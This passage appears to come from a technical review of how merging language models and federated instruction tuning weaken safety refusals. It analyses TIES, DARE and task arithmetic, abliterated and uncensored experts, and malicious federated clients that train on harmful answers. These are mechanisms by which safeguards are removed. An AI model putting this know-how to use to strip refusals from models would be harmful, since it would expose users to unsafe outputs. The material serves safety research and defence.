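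Interference between the experts, the problem that TIES addresses, could also make the merged model less safe. Each expert's safety training changed the weights differently, and a plain average of seven experts shrinks a change that only one of them made to a seventh of its size. DARE's random deletions add error to what remains. The merged model could then answer a request that every expert would have refused.

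Merging can damage abilities that every member has. In *Souper-Model* (2025), a DARE-TIES merge of three models with 70 billion parameters scored below all three on four of five benchmarks. On two of them it scored only 8.1 and 2.1, while the weakest of the separate models scored 41.6 and 36.8. The merge was a baseline for a competing method, so better settings may well have existed. Merging can also damage safety-related skills. The Gemma merges by Choudhary and colleagues lost most of one expert's ability to label harmful prompts, even though neither of the two experts helped with harm.

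Neither example shows refusals disappearing, though. Nobody can check whether the public seven-model merge answered requests that all seven members had refused, because Hammoud and colleagues published its total score but not which prompts it failed on. They also did not report its merge base or merging weights. A merge of seven models that all score above 90%, made with the same settings, would have isolated the effect of merging. Without that comparison, the 53.0% could reflect inherited harm, interference, or both. Hammoud and colleagues noticed that the merge was not consistently better than its members at other tasks, which fits general damage from merging but doesn't prove it.

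### How later papers describe the 2024 result

Some later papers nonetheless cite the 2024 study as evidence that safe models merge into unsafe ones. In *AlignMerge*, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) write that the study found highly misaligned merges "even when each component model is individually safe". Li and colleagues cite it just before stating that merged models can answer harmful queries that both parents would reject.

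The 2024 paper contains no such result. Every set of models in it included at least one expert that gave safe answers to at most 65% of the harmful prompts. Hammoud and colleagues claimed that including a misaligned model can make the merge misaligned "even if some of the original experts are aligned", but the claim was retold with "each" in place of "some".

In its next sentence, *AlignMerge* attributes the drop to a single misaligned expert, which contradicts the statement that every component was safe. It also credits Hammoud and colleagues with results for Fisher-weighted averaging (a merging method that gives more weight to parameters that matter more to an expert) and with findings on jailbreaks, toxicity and perplexity. Hammoud and colleagues tested none of these. Zhe and colleagues correctly describe the study as evidence that unsafe behaviour can pass from an expert into the merged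 model.

The error matters to anyone who makes merges because, if safe models regularly merged into unsafe ones, testing the experts beforehand would be of little use. The evidence from pairs suggests that this testing removes the main known cause of the loss. Hammoud and colleagues themselves recommend assessing every model before merging. For merges of many experts, the evidence is too thin to rely on that alone, so the finished merge also needs to be tested.

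### What counts as a safe answer

The scores could be misleading, because the safe-response rate also counts safe answers that are not refusals. In their method diagram, Hammoud and colleagues give an apology and plain advice not to poison food as examples of refusals, and both are safe. But a model too damaged to write usable instructions could also score well, even if it never refused anything.

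Mistakes of this sort make a merge look safer than it is, so they cannot have created the losses. The opposite mistake could create a loss. If the aligned expert refuses a borderline question and the merge gives a harmless answer that the judge labels unsafe, the score falls. The two-classifier rule that Ma and colleagues used reduces this risk, and they still found a clear loss with every aligned model. Over-strict judging may inflate some of the measured losses, but it is unlikely to account for most of them.

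### Broken text in merged models

Holtzman and colleagues, as cited in *MixCE* (2023), use the term degeneration for text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a repetitive loop. Unmerged models also produce such text, and researchers disagree about the cause.

Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* that merging can make text degenerate in places even when overall performance seems to improve. They studied sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and different kinds of fine-tuning, and merged them by task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES to bring them closer to various human preferences. Some merges interpolated between the original models, and others extrapolated past one of them. The finding means that a good average score doesn't guarantee that individual answers are readable.

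Measurements in *DARTS* (2026) suggest how interference might lead to broken text. At the last layer of a merged Llama-2-7B, the internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output) differed from those of each fine-tuned expert, by an amount that depended on the position in the text. Earlier work on image models had linked larger differences of this kind to worse performance. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it, so an early error could spoil the rest of an answer. This explanation is plausible, but the measurements don't establish every step.

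How much could broken text distort a safety score? Suppose that a share $d$ of the answers is broken and the judge labels all of those safe. If $r$ is the safe-response rate among the readable answers, the measured rate $s$ is

$$s = d + (1-d)\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{s-d}{1-d}$$

The grid-search TIES merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH scored 72.7% for safety. If a tenth of its answers had been broken but counted as safe, the safe rate among the readable ones would have been 69.7%. If a fifth had been broken, it would have been 65.9%, close to MAmmoTH's own 64.8%. These shares are hypothetical because Hammoud and colleagues did not report how many answers were broken, but a modest share would be enough to hide much of the loss in safety.

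The same problem barely affects the aligned-only controls. The Llama 2 merge by Li and colleagues gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the prompts. The true rate among readable answers could be 20% only if more than 90% of the merge's answers were broken. That is very unlikely, because the merge scored 50.8% on MMLU, between its parents' 46.8% and 51.7%, and its perplexity on encyclopedia text was also between theirs. The Llama 3 merge had a lower perplexity than either parent.

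Such checks rule out a general breakdown but can miss a local one. Hammoud and colleagues measured domain accuracy on multiple-choice and two-option questions, which don't require a model to write a coherent paragraph. For the safety test, they let each model write up to 512 tokens using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and is known for producing repetitive text. The mathematics problems that Ma and colleagues used are more informative, since a model normally has to write out a solution. Their Qwen merge solved as many as the unmerged Qwen but gave more than twice as many harmful answers, so at least in that case the text was probably coherent and the loss of safety real.

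Choudhary and colleagues counted refusals, which biases the result in the opposite direction, because a broken answer is not a refusal and so lowers the merge's safety score. If a study reported both refusals and harmful answers for the same prompts, the remaining answers would be the evasive and garbled ones.

### Direct requests and jailbreaks

Most of these tests used plain harmful requests. Hammoud, Ma, Li and their colleagues all did so, as did Zhe and colleagues in their control. A jailbreak rewords or extends a request to get around a model's refusals, so a model that declines the plain version may still answer the disguised one. Zhe and colleagues found that merges of safe fine-tunes gave almost no harmful answers to plain requests but were easier to jailbreak than the individual fine-tunes. The aligned-only controls therefore support only the claim that merging two safe models leaves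 their response to plain requests largely intact.

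## Why can one expert's missing refusals carry over to the whole?

One might expect a merged model to get its chemistry from the domain model and its refusals from the chat model, since a domain model that never learned to refuse seems to have nothing to pass on about refusing. Whether that can happen depends on the merge base, on how the merging method resolves conflicting weight changes, and perhaps on which model's changes are larger.

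### How adding an expert can subtract alignment

Write $P$ for the pre-trained weights that both models share. Let $A$ be the changes that instruction tuning and safety training made to produce the aligned model, and $E$ the changes that produced the expert. The two models are then $P+A$ and $P+E$. If the aligned model is the merge base, the task vector is

$$\tau = (P+E)-(P+A) = E-A$$

and task arithmetic gives

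$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = P+A+\lambda(E-A) = P+(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E$$

The task vector contains $-A$, so adding it undoes part of the aligned model's training, even if $E$ has nothing to do with refusals. Suppose safety training raised some parameter by 0.4 and the expert left it at its pre-trained value. The task vector's entry for that parameter is −0.4, so a merge at $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps only half of the increase.

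With the pre-trained model as the merge base, each set of changes has its own merging weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = P+\lambda_A A+\lambda_E E$$

Setting $\lambda_A = 1$ and $\lambda_E = 0.5$ keeps all of the aligned model's changes and adds half of the expert's. If both weights are 0.5, the two formulas give the same model. For plain task arithmetic, then, using an aligned model as the merge base does harm only by forcing the two weights to add up to one.

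Adding a second expert to an aligned merge base makes the subtraction worse, because both task vectors contain $-A$. Task arithmetic then multiplies the aligned changes by $1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2$, which is negative if the merging weights add up to more than one. Such a merge would apply the aligned model's training changes in reverse. TIES averages the task vectors, so it avoids this overshoot at ordinary weights, but its sign election doesn't prevent the removal of safety training. Where safety training changed a parameter and neither expert did, both task vectors have the same entry, so TIES keeps the sign that removes the change.

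None of this applies if the expert's makers started from the aligned model. Then $E = A+D$, where $D$ is whatever they changed afterwards. The task vector is $D$, and the merge is $P+A+\lambda D$. The merged model loses alignment only to the extent that $D$ undoes it. An abliterated expert is the extreme case, because its $D$ is an edit that removes refusals.

These formulas describe the weights, and behaviour need not change in proportion to them. At the merging weight of 0.6 that Ma, Shi and colleagues used, the merged weights retain 40% of what abliteration had removed, but the share of the safety gap that remained varied widely.

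### What the model cards show

The model cards settle which case applies to the domain models. According to Saama AI Labs' *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, the developers fine-tuned OpenBioLLM-8B from the pre-trained Llama 3 and not from the chat version. TIGER-Lab's *MAmmoTH2 7B Plus* likewise gives the original Mistral and Llama 3 as the starting points for the MAmmoTH-2 models. Both experts in the two-model merges of Hammoud and colleagues therefore have the form $P+E$, and merging them into an instruction-tuned merge base did subtract alignment. (The TIGER-Lab card doesn't say which release of Mistral it means. If Mistral-7B-Instruct descends from another release, the task vector also contains the difference between the two.)

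This also means that these two experts never had the chat models' safety training, so their low scores are not examples of fine-tuning weakening refusals. OpenBioLLM did get some preference training on Nectar, a public collection of ranked answers, and this may explain some of its safe answers.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, used the other kind of merge base, the pre-trained Llama 3, to merge Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Replete-Coder, a code model built on Llama 3 8B. A repost of Replete-Coder's card, *Replete Coder Llama3 8B GGUF*, describes its training data as "100% uncensored", with three quarters about code and the rest general instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct alone gave harmful answers to 21.5% of HarmBench requests, Replete-Coder to 61.25%, and their merge by task arithmetic to 38.0%.

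A pre-trained merge base therefore doesn't prevent the loss, and forced subtraction can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is loose, though, because Ma, Liu and colleagues searched merging weights between 0.5 and 1.0 and did not report which ones they used for this merge, so they may have scaled down the aligned changes anyway. None of these studies merged the same pair on both kinds of merge base with everything else equal. The subtraction follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has tested how much of the measured loss it causes.

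### How TIES lets the larger change win

The next example uses a pre-trained model as the merge base and represents the two models being merged as task vectors. Each vector lists invented changes to the same four parameters. TIES drops the smallest entry of each vector before it elects signs.

| Parameter | Aligned change | Unaligned change | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
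| 2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.05 | −0.3 |

Trimming removes both entries for parameter 3. The remaining entries for parameter 1 add up to −0.2, so TIES chooses the negative sign, discards the aligned 0.4 and keeps the full −0.6. The same happens at parameter 4. At parameter 2 the signs agree, so TIES averages the entries.

The plain average is also on the unaligned side at parameters 1 and 4, but only slightly, at −0.1 and −0.05. TIES uses the unaligned expert's full values there, so the merge keeps none of the aligned model's changes, even though the unaligned changes were only one and a half times as large. This loss matters if those two parameters affect refusals.

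Doubling all the aligned changes reverses the outcome, because TIES selects changes by size, regardless of whether they are harmful or safe. The entries for parameter 1 become 0.8 and −0.6, so TIES chooses the positive sign and keeps 0.8 in full. For parameter 4, it also keeps the aligned model's value, now 0.4.

TIES works differently on the same numbers when the aligned model is the merge base. The single task vector $E-A$ is (−1.0, 0.1, −0.05, −0.5). Its largest entries are at the two parameters where the models disagree, so trimming by size keeps exactly those entries. At $\lambda = 1$ the merge again has −0.6 and −0.3 there. Larger aligned changes would not help this time, because they would increase the disagreement and make those entries even more likely to survive trimming.

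### Why DARE favours neither expert

DARE deletes entries at random, so an expert's large changes are no more likely to survive than its small ones. For parameter 1, with a drop probability of 0.5, the aligned expert's 0.4 becomes 0 or 0.8, and the unaligned expert's −0.6 becomes 0 or −1.2. The four equally likely sums are 0, 0.8, −1.2 and −0.4. Their mean is −0.2, the same as the sum without DARE. On average, DARE followed by task arithmetic gives each expert the same influence as task arithmetic alone.

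Any single merge will differ from that expectation. Rescaling makes the entries that survive deletion overshoot, and on an aligned merge base the overshoot can be very large. If DARE keeps a quarter of the entries, it multiplies each survivor by four. A parameter that safety training raised by 0.4 and the expert's fine-tuning left unchanged then has a one-in-four chance of ending up at $0.4-1.6=-1.2$ when $\lambda = 1$. Its expected value is still zero, the same as the expert's. The errors grow with the size of the entries, so deletion disturbs a large task vector more than a small one.

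Combining TIES with DARE at a high drop probability removes most of the advantage that TIES gives to larger changes, because two changes can conflict only if both survive deletion. At a drop probability of 0.9, DARE deletes both changes to parameter 1 in 81% of draws. The unaligned change decides the value in 10% of draws and the aligned change in 9%. The expected value is −0.24, close to the −0.2 of simple addition and far from the −0.6 of TIES alone.

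### Does the larger task vector really prevail?

In the Gemma experiment, where the refusals survived, Choudhary and colleagues took the measurements that the 2024 study lacked. They trained the refuser and the harm classifier from the same instruction-tuned Gemma with identical learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs, so the difference between the two task vectors came mostly from the quantity of data. In each layer, the refuser's task vector was between 0.84 and 1.41 long, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the classifier's.

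The two vectors were nearly unrelated in overall direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Such vectors can still have opposite signs at many parameters. Where the signs conflicted, the refuser's change prevailed 73.5% of the time.

The merging methods also differed in the way the TIES example suggests. Classification accuracy fell to 12.7% with linear averaging, but to 0.6% with TIES and 0.8% with DARE-TIES. SLERP gave almost the same result as linear averaging, at 12.9%, because the models were so close together that MergeKit treated the arc between them as a straight line. Guessing among four labels would score about 25%, so the merged models must often have failed to give a valid label, probably because they refused.

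Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a geometric reason to expect the longer task vector to prevail. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are at right angles and $\delta$ is the length of $\tau_1$ divided by that of $\tau_2$, then

$$\cos(\tau_1+\tau_2,\ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \cos(\tau_1+\tau_2,\ \tau_1)=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

In the Gemma experiment, the refuser's vector is four to five times as long as the classifier's, so their sum has a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the refuser's vector and only 0.20 to 0.24 with the classifier's.

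That geometry is correct, but it doesn't quite prove that the merge must lose the smaller expert's skill, because the merge contains the same amount of $\tau_1$ however long $\tau_2$ is. The longer vector overrides the shorter one only if it also changes the model's answers to the prompts the shorter one was meant for. This is likely with a refuser and a harm classifier, since both respond to harmful prompts. A chemistry expert and a refuser might interfere less.

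### Experiments that changed the size

Yoshida and colleagues deliberately varied the size of task vectors, though in image classifiers. They fine-tuned CLIP models on eight tasks with the same learning rate, then replaced one of the eight with a version trained at ten times that rate. The higher rate made task vectors five to seven times as long. The merged model's accuracy, averaged over the eight possible replacements, fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. The larger loss with TIES makes sense because TIES selects changes by size.

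They then shrank the long task vector and briefly retrained the shrunken expert to imitate the original, which restored the skill it had lost. Merges with the retrained expert recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, reaching 73.1% with TIES. This is good evidence that unequal lengths damage merges, although the retraining may have changed more than length. Shrinking the long vector also worked better than stretching the short ones. However, the experiment measured accuracy on images, and no comparable test exists for refusals.

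An expert's confidence mattered as well as its size. Merges of experts trained to be less confident in their predictions did even worse, with TIES falling from 74.0% to 54.5%. If the same holds for language models, how firmly an expert refuses could affect whether its refusals survive merging, separately from how far its weights have moved.

Choudhary and colleagues came closest to intervening on refusals when they retrained the refusal model on less data. The share of its weight changes larger than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. The classifier's accuracy still did not recover with three of the four merging methods, which suggests that the size of the changes alone did not decide the outcome. Linear averaging and SLERP each scored 10.5%, and TIES scored 0.4%. Only DARE-TIES shifted toward the classifier, labeling 20.0% of prompts correctly, the most of any merge, and keeping the fewest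 refusals.

The researchers interpret this as causal evidence for the role of size, though they note that the new refuser was also weaker on its own. That interpretation is rather generous, because the result agrees with the size explanation in one method and leaves the classifier's collapse unexplained in the others. The DARE-TIES result also comes from one merge per condition, so chance deletions could have contributed to the reversal. A cleaner test would merge the two original experts with their task vectors scaled to equal length, which the researchers left to future work.

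To look for the damage inside the model, the researchers also switched off some of Gemma-3-1B's 104 attention heads, components that let it draw on earlier words in the text, to find a small set that each model needed. The classifier needed 76 heads and the refuser 63, with 46 in common. After linear averaging, 82% of the heads that only the refuser had needed were still necessary, compared with 43% of those that only the classifier had needed.

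This fits the idea that the refuser's changes displaced the classifier's, although every merge still relied on roughly half to two thirds of the classifier's heads. Those heads were not enough for a merge to classify well. With DARE-TIES, only 5 of the refuser's 17 exclusive heads remained necessary, yet that merge refused more attacks than any other. The list of surviving heads therefore doesn't show whether a merge will refuse.

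### Training the safety expert for longer

If larger weight changes give an expert more influence on a merge, longer training might strengthen the merge's refusals, since more training steps usually move the weights further. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models*, measured refusals at different training durations in three sizes of Qwen 3.5. They trained one expert each for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety, and merged all five. For each expert, they found the training step with the lowest error on held-out data, then saved versions trained for 0.25 to 5 times that many steps.

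The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that the merges refused, so higher is safer. The durations are multiples of each expert's best stopping point.

| Model | Method | 1× (%) | 3× (%) | 5× (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Simple averaging | 12.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| | Task arithmetic | 30.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| | TIES | 36.0 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| | DARE-TIES | 37.5 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Simple averaging | 25.5 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
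| | Task arithmetic | 42.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| | TIES | 53.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| | DARE-TIES | 53.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 |

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that TIES and DARE-TIES retain more refusals when the experts have trained past their best stopping point. Their results support this for both methods only in the 4B model. In the 2B model, DARE-TIES retained more refusals with longer training, but TIES lost more than half of its refusals when the experts trained for three times the usual duration. The 0.8B model showed no clear trend with either method. Simple averaging did worse with long training at every size.

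The experiment can't isolate the effect of training the safety expert longer, because all five experts were trained longer together. The other four experts' changes presumably grew along with the safety expert's, which could have cancelled out any advantage in size. Training only the safety expert for longer would have tested the idea directly.

The differences between methods at 1× are easier to interpret. Averaging five experts leaves a fifth of the safety expert's changes, the same kind of dilution as in the merge-base formula. Task arithmetic doesn't resolve sign conflicts either, but it can use larger merging weights, and the 4B model merged this way refused 42.0% of requests, compared with 25.5% under averaging. Dilution alone may therefore explain much of the loss under averaging. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest instead that safety training makes a localised change, which TIES and DARE-TIES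 preserve. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not measure where the changes were and ran the random deletions with only one seed.

### Do safety and skill compete for the same weights?

If a small change to a weight can be essential to a refusal, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Ma, Liu and colleagues argue that merging methods fail for this reason and because the weights that matter for safety overlap with those that matter for mathematics and code. They call these weights "neurons" and score each one by how strongly it affects the model's error.

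In Llama 3 8B, the top 20% of weights for safety overlapped substantially with the top 20% for mathematics or code in most layers, especially the attention layers. The overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.11. Overlap above that level shows that both skills depend on some of the same weights, but not that they need those weights to move in opposite directions. General language ability could produce this correlation, since refusing and solving a problem both require coherent text.

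In an experiment on Mistral-7B, researchers tested the claim by merging a chat model and a mathematics model. Their own merging method has a step that leaves out changes to weights that matter to more than one expert, and they ran the method with and without it. The step reduced the share of HarmBench requests that received harmful answers from 63.0% to 16.0%, but it also reduced the share of GSM8K problems solved from 72.9% to 50.3%.

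It is less clear why leaving out the shared weights made the merge safer. Doing so also removed the whole benefit of adding the mathematics model, since the chat model alone solved 50.2% of the problems. But discarding the mathematics model can't explain the safety score, because the chat model alone gave harmful answers to 54.75% of the requests. The merge was far safer than either parent, and preventing a collision between their weights shouldn't improve safety that much. A useful control would leave out an equal number of weights chosen at random. Ma, Liu and colleagues tried random selection in an earlier step of the method, but the resulting merge could no longer follow instructions, so they had no meaningful safety score to compare.

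Another explanation is that the experts conflict in what they compute, regardless of which weights they use. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) attributes failed merges to incompatible tasks more than to the choice of merging method, and relates the failure to the distance between the experts' internal activations. If two experts' activations for the same prompt are a distance $d$ apart, the merged model's activations must be at least $d/2$ away from those of one expert. An expert that refuses a harmful request and one that complies need to produce opposite answers, so their activations may well be far apart.

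This bound doesn't predict which expert's behavior the merged model will lose. The theorem behind the explanation also assumes that every weighted average of the experts has a similarly low training loss. That is plausible for experts in chemistry and mathematics, but doubtful for one expert that refuses harmful requests and another that complies, because each would have a high loss on the other's answers to those requests.

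## Does the damage grow with the unaligned expert's weight?

A direct experiment would keep the experts, the merge base and the merging method fixed, raise the unaligned expert's merging weight from 0 to 1 in small steps, and test each merge on the same harmful prompts. A brief search found no such results for TIES or DARE, and results at only a few weights for task arithmetic. Those results show more damage at higher weights, but they are inconsistent on whether it grows steadily or appears only at high weights.

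### Merges measured at more than one weight

Ma, Shi and colleagues merged abliterated experts into aligned models at weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Zhou and Rodolà mixed an adapter trained on bad medical advice with a benign one at weights of 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows the share of the safety gap that these merges kept. The second column shows the share they would have kept if safety fell in proportion to the unaligned expert's weight.

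| Unaligned expert's weight | Proportional loss | Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated expert | Qwen2.5-7B, abliterated expert | Qwen2.5-14B, bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.68 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

With 400 requests, each share of safety kept has a sampling error of more than 0.1 either way, so the results for the abliterated Qwen merges can't be distinguished from a straight line. Llama's share was about 0.2 higher than proportional loss would predict at both weights. Since the share must reach 0 at a weight of 1, Llama loses most of its safety in the last part of the range. The medical adapter is the most extreme case, causing almost no broad misalignment at half weight, with nine tenths of the misalignment appearing above a weight of 0.6. However, the medical adapter's column measures bad answers to ordinary questions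 rather than compliance with harmful requests.

A lower weight therefore reduces the damage, but a weight of 0.4 still causes some. At that weight, the Llama merge gave about 8 more harmful answers per hundred requests than the aligned model, and the Qwen merge gave about 13 more. Li and colleagues also tested models built to become harmful when merged. Harmful scores were fairly low up to a weight of about 0.4 and highest at 1.0, but that weight scaled both experts' task vectors together.

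### Why the 2024 grid search does not settle it

Hammoud and colleagues made enough merges to plot the missing curve of safety against the unaligned expert's weight. They tried ten SLERP weights for each pair, from 0.1 to 1.0, and for the trio they tried five weights between 0.1 and 1.0 at each of three densities. But for each method they published only one safety score, for the merge with the best domain accuracy, and they didn't report that merge's weight.

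Combining scores from different methods would not show whether the damage grows with the expert's weight, because the same weight adds a different amount of the expert in each method. At a density of 0.25, for example, DARE adds more of the expert on average than TIES does, because only DARE rescales the changes it keeps. The models are public, so anyone could repeat the SLERP search and score all ten merges of each pair for safety without any training.

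### Federated training as a test of dose

The most detailed evidence on dose comes from federated learning, in which several parties train one model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains its copy on private data and returns the result, and the server averages the returned copies into a new shared model. Then the next round begins. With $p_k$ for client $k$'s share of the training examples, each round computes

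$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_k p_k\,\theta_k^t$$

Federated instruction tuning repeatedly merges clients' models by weighted averaging. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some clients train on harmful answers. They started from the pre-trained Llama 2 7B and used ten clients with 500 examples each. Seven benign clients had real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Three malicious clients had harmful requests paired with harmful answers, either from BeaverTails or from a set the researchers generated with another model. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random, and each trained for ten steps.

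When the benign clients used LMSYS-Chat and there were no malicious clients, the final model gave safe answers to 66.2% of AdvBench prompts, according to MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers. With three malicious clients, the rate fell to 26.0% when they used the BeaverTails data and 11.4% when they used the generated data. The model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions barely changed. Ye and colleagues measured safety at only one ratio of malicious clients, 30%, so their results don't show how the damage grows with that ratio.

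In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) varied the ratio of malicious to benign clients. They kept the ten clients, 100 rounds and same kinds of data, and trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with zero, two, three, four or five malicious clients. They scored the answers with MD-Judge and with a simpler rule that searches the text for set patterns. The table shows scores averaged over their four combinations of benign and malicious data, and higher scores are safer.

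| Malicious clients out of ten | Llama, MD-Judge (%) | Llama, pattern rule (%) | Qwen, MD-Judge (%) | Qwen, pattern rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 87.1 | 95.9 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 56.2 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 50.5 | 34.9 | 59.3 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 45.3 | 16.9 | 44.1 |

Safety fell in every column as the number of malicious clients increased. Scores for individual combinations occasionally rose, but only slightly compared with the overall fall. In one combination, Llama's score under the pattern rule rose from 52.9% to 56.5% between three and four malicious clients.

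The first two malicious clients caused most of the damage. If the loss were proportional to the number of malicious clients, they would account for 40% of the fall between zero and five. For Llama they accounted for 87% by MD-Judge and 74% by the pattern rule, and for Qwen 58% and 55%. Part of Llama's early drop is a floor effect, since a score of 13.5% can't fall much further. Tao and colleagues did not test a single malicious client, so we can't tell from the table whether the damage starts with the first one.

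This is the opposite of the pattern in the Llama merges, where most of the loss came at high weights. The federated setting differs from a single merge in several ways that could explain the difference.

### How repeated rounds differ from one merge

One difference is that clients are chosen at random each round. With two malicious clients out of ten and three chosen per round, 47% of rounds include neither of them. Another 47% include one, which has a third of the weight in that round's average, and the remaining 7% include both, which together have two thirds. The malicious share averages 20% over the run but is never 20% in any single round.

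More importantly, every client starts each round from the shared model, whereas an expert in an ordinary merge trains once, alone, and is averaged once. A malicious client can move the shared model towards compliance again each time the server picks it, but benign clients can move it back, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

A simple model makes this concrete. Let $u$ be the shared model's position between fully safe (0) and fully unsafe (1), and let $m$ be the malicious share. In one round, a malicious client moves its copy a fraction $r_m$ of the remaining distance to 1, and a benign client moves its copy a fraction $r_b$ of the distance back to 0. Averaging gives

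$$u_{t+1} = u_t + m\,r_m(1-u_t) - (1-m)\,r_b\,u_t$$

and after many rounds $u$ settles where the two pushes balance:

$$u^* = \frac{m\,r_m}{m\,r_m + (1-m)\,r_b}$$

If both kinds of client push equally hard, $u^*$ equals the malicious share $m$, and a hundred rounds do no more harm than one proportional merge. If malicious clients push four times as hard, $u^*$ is 0.50, 0.63, 0.73 and 0.80 for malicious shares of 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Qwen's measured losses at those shares, as fractions of its MD-Judge score without an attack, were 0.48, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.82.

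That agreement is surprisingly close for such a crude model. The factor of four was chosen to fit the data, and the comparison assumes that a federation of malicious clients alone would score zero. Llama would need a factor of about fifteen, and fits less well. Still, a malicious client could plausibly have a larger effect than a benign one, because all of its examples teach compliance with harmful requests, whereas many of the conversations in a benign client's data presumably contain nothing to refuse. Ye and colleagues also point out that training on ordinary questions and training on harmful ones have similar aims, since both reward direct and detailed answers. Benign training may therefore do little to restore refusals.

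The unaligned experts also differ. The malicious clients learned to give harmful answers, while the domain and uncensored models in most merging experiments merely lack refusals. Ye and colleagues also started from a model without safety training, so the federated model had to learn to refuse while some clients were training it to comply. In merging experiments that include an aligned model, that model has already learned to refuse.

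For these reasons, the 20% in the table doesn't translate into a merging weight of 0.2, but in merging, too, a benign majority doesn't guarantee safety.

Tao and colleagues also tested a defence that directly reduces malicious clients' weight. They trained a classifier to recognise malicious updates and multiplied each client's weight in the average by $(1-\rho)^7$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of its training steps that the classifier flagged. A client with half its steps flagged keeps less than 1% of its normal weight. The server also skipped a round if nearly all the chosen clients looked malicious. With three malicious clients and the BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat data, the defence raised Llama's MD-Judge score from 14.8% to 77.1%, about the same as the 75.8% without malicious clients.

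The clients and their data were the same in both runs, so this is good evidence that the malicious clients' weight in the average caused the loss. However, the runs compared only full weight with almost none, and tested nothing in between. Seven older methods for limiting suspicious clients left the score between 11% and 21%.

### Diluting an aligned model with its own base

One published sweep does vary the merge weight in small steps, of 0.1, although it has no unaligned expert in the usual sense. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merged instruction-tuned models with the pre-trained models they were built from. The pre-trained model is the limiting case of an expert that has learned nothing, so the merge weakens the effect of the aligned model's training without adding anything that opposes it.

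The researchers measured safety with ToxiGen, a benchmark built on implicit hate speech, where higher scores are safer. Gemma-3-12B scored 43.2 before instruction tuning and 86.4 after. Giving the pre-trained model 10% of the weight in a merge lowered the score to 58.2, about two thirds of the way back to the pre-trained score. Scores then fell more slowly and reached the pre-trained model's level at about equal weights. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 82.8 to 58.1 at 10% and stayed there, slightly below the pre-trained model's 60.3.

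The same 10% did much less harm to Gemma's ability to follow instructions. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit formatting and length rules, fell only from 77.1 to 76.2. The sweep confirms that safety scores fall towards the pre-trained model's level, but it is weak evidence that they fall abruptly. Even a small share of an unaligned expert would be dangerous if refusals dropped as suddenly as the ToxiGen score, but ToxiGen does not test refusals. The pre-trained Gemma and three different merges also all scored exactly 43.2 on it, which suggests a floor, perhaps from models that give the same reply to every item. A difference in prompt format between the official models and the merges could also have produced the sudden first drop.

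### Must a gradual change in weights change refusals gradually?

A small change to a model's weights changes its scores for each possible next word only slightly, but that can be enough to change the answer. With the greedy decoding that Hammoud and colleagues used, a merged model might begin with an apology at one setting of the unaligned expert's weight and with instructions at a slightly higher one, because the ranking of two words with nearly equal scores has reversed.

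Suppose that, on some prompt, the aligned model prefers refusing to complying by a margin $a$, and the unaligned expert prefers complying by a margin $b$. If the merge's margin moved in a straight line between them, it would be

$$g(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,a - \lambda\,b, \qquad \text{which reaches zero at} \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The merge refuses this prompt below $\lambda^*$ and complies above it. Each prompt has its own $\lambda^*$, so the safe-response rate at a given weight is the share of prompts whose $\lambda^*$ is above that weight. If the $\lambda^*$ values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rate falls in a straight line. If they cluster around one weight, the rate drops sharply there. Both shapes are compatible with smooth changes inside the model, so the differing Llama, Qwen and medical-advice results need not contradict each other.

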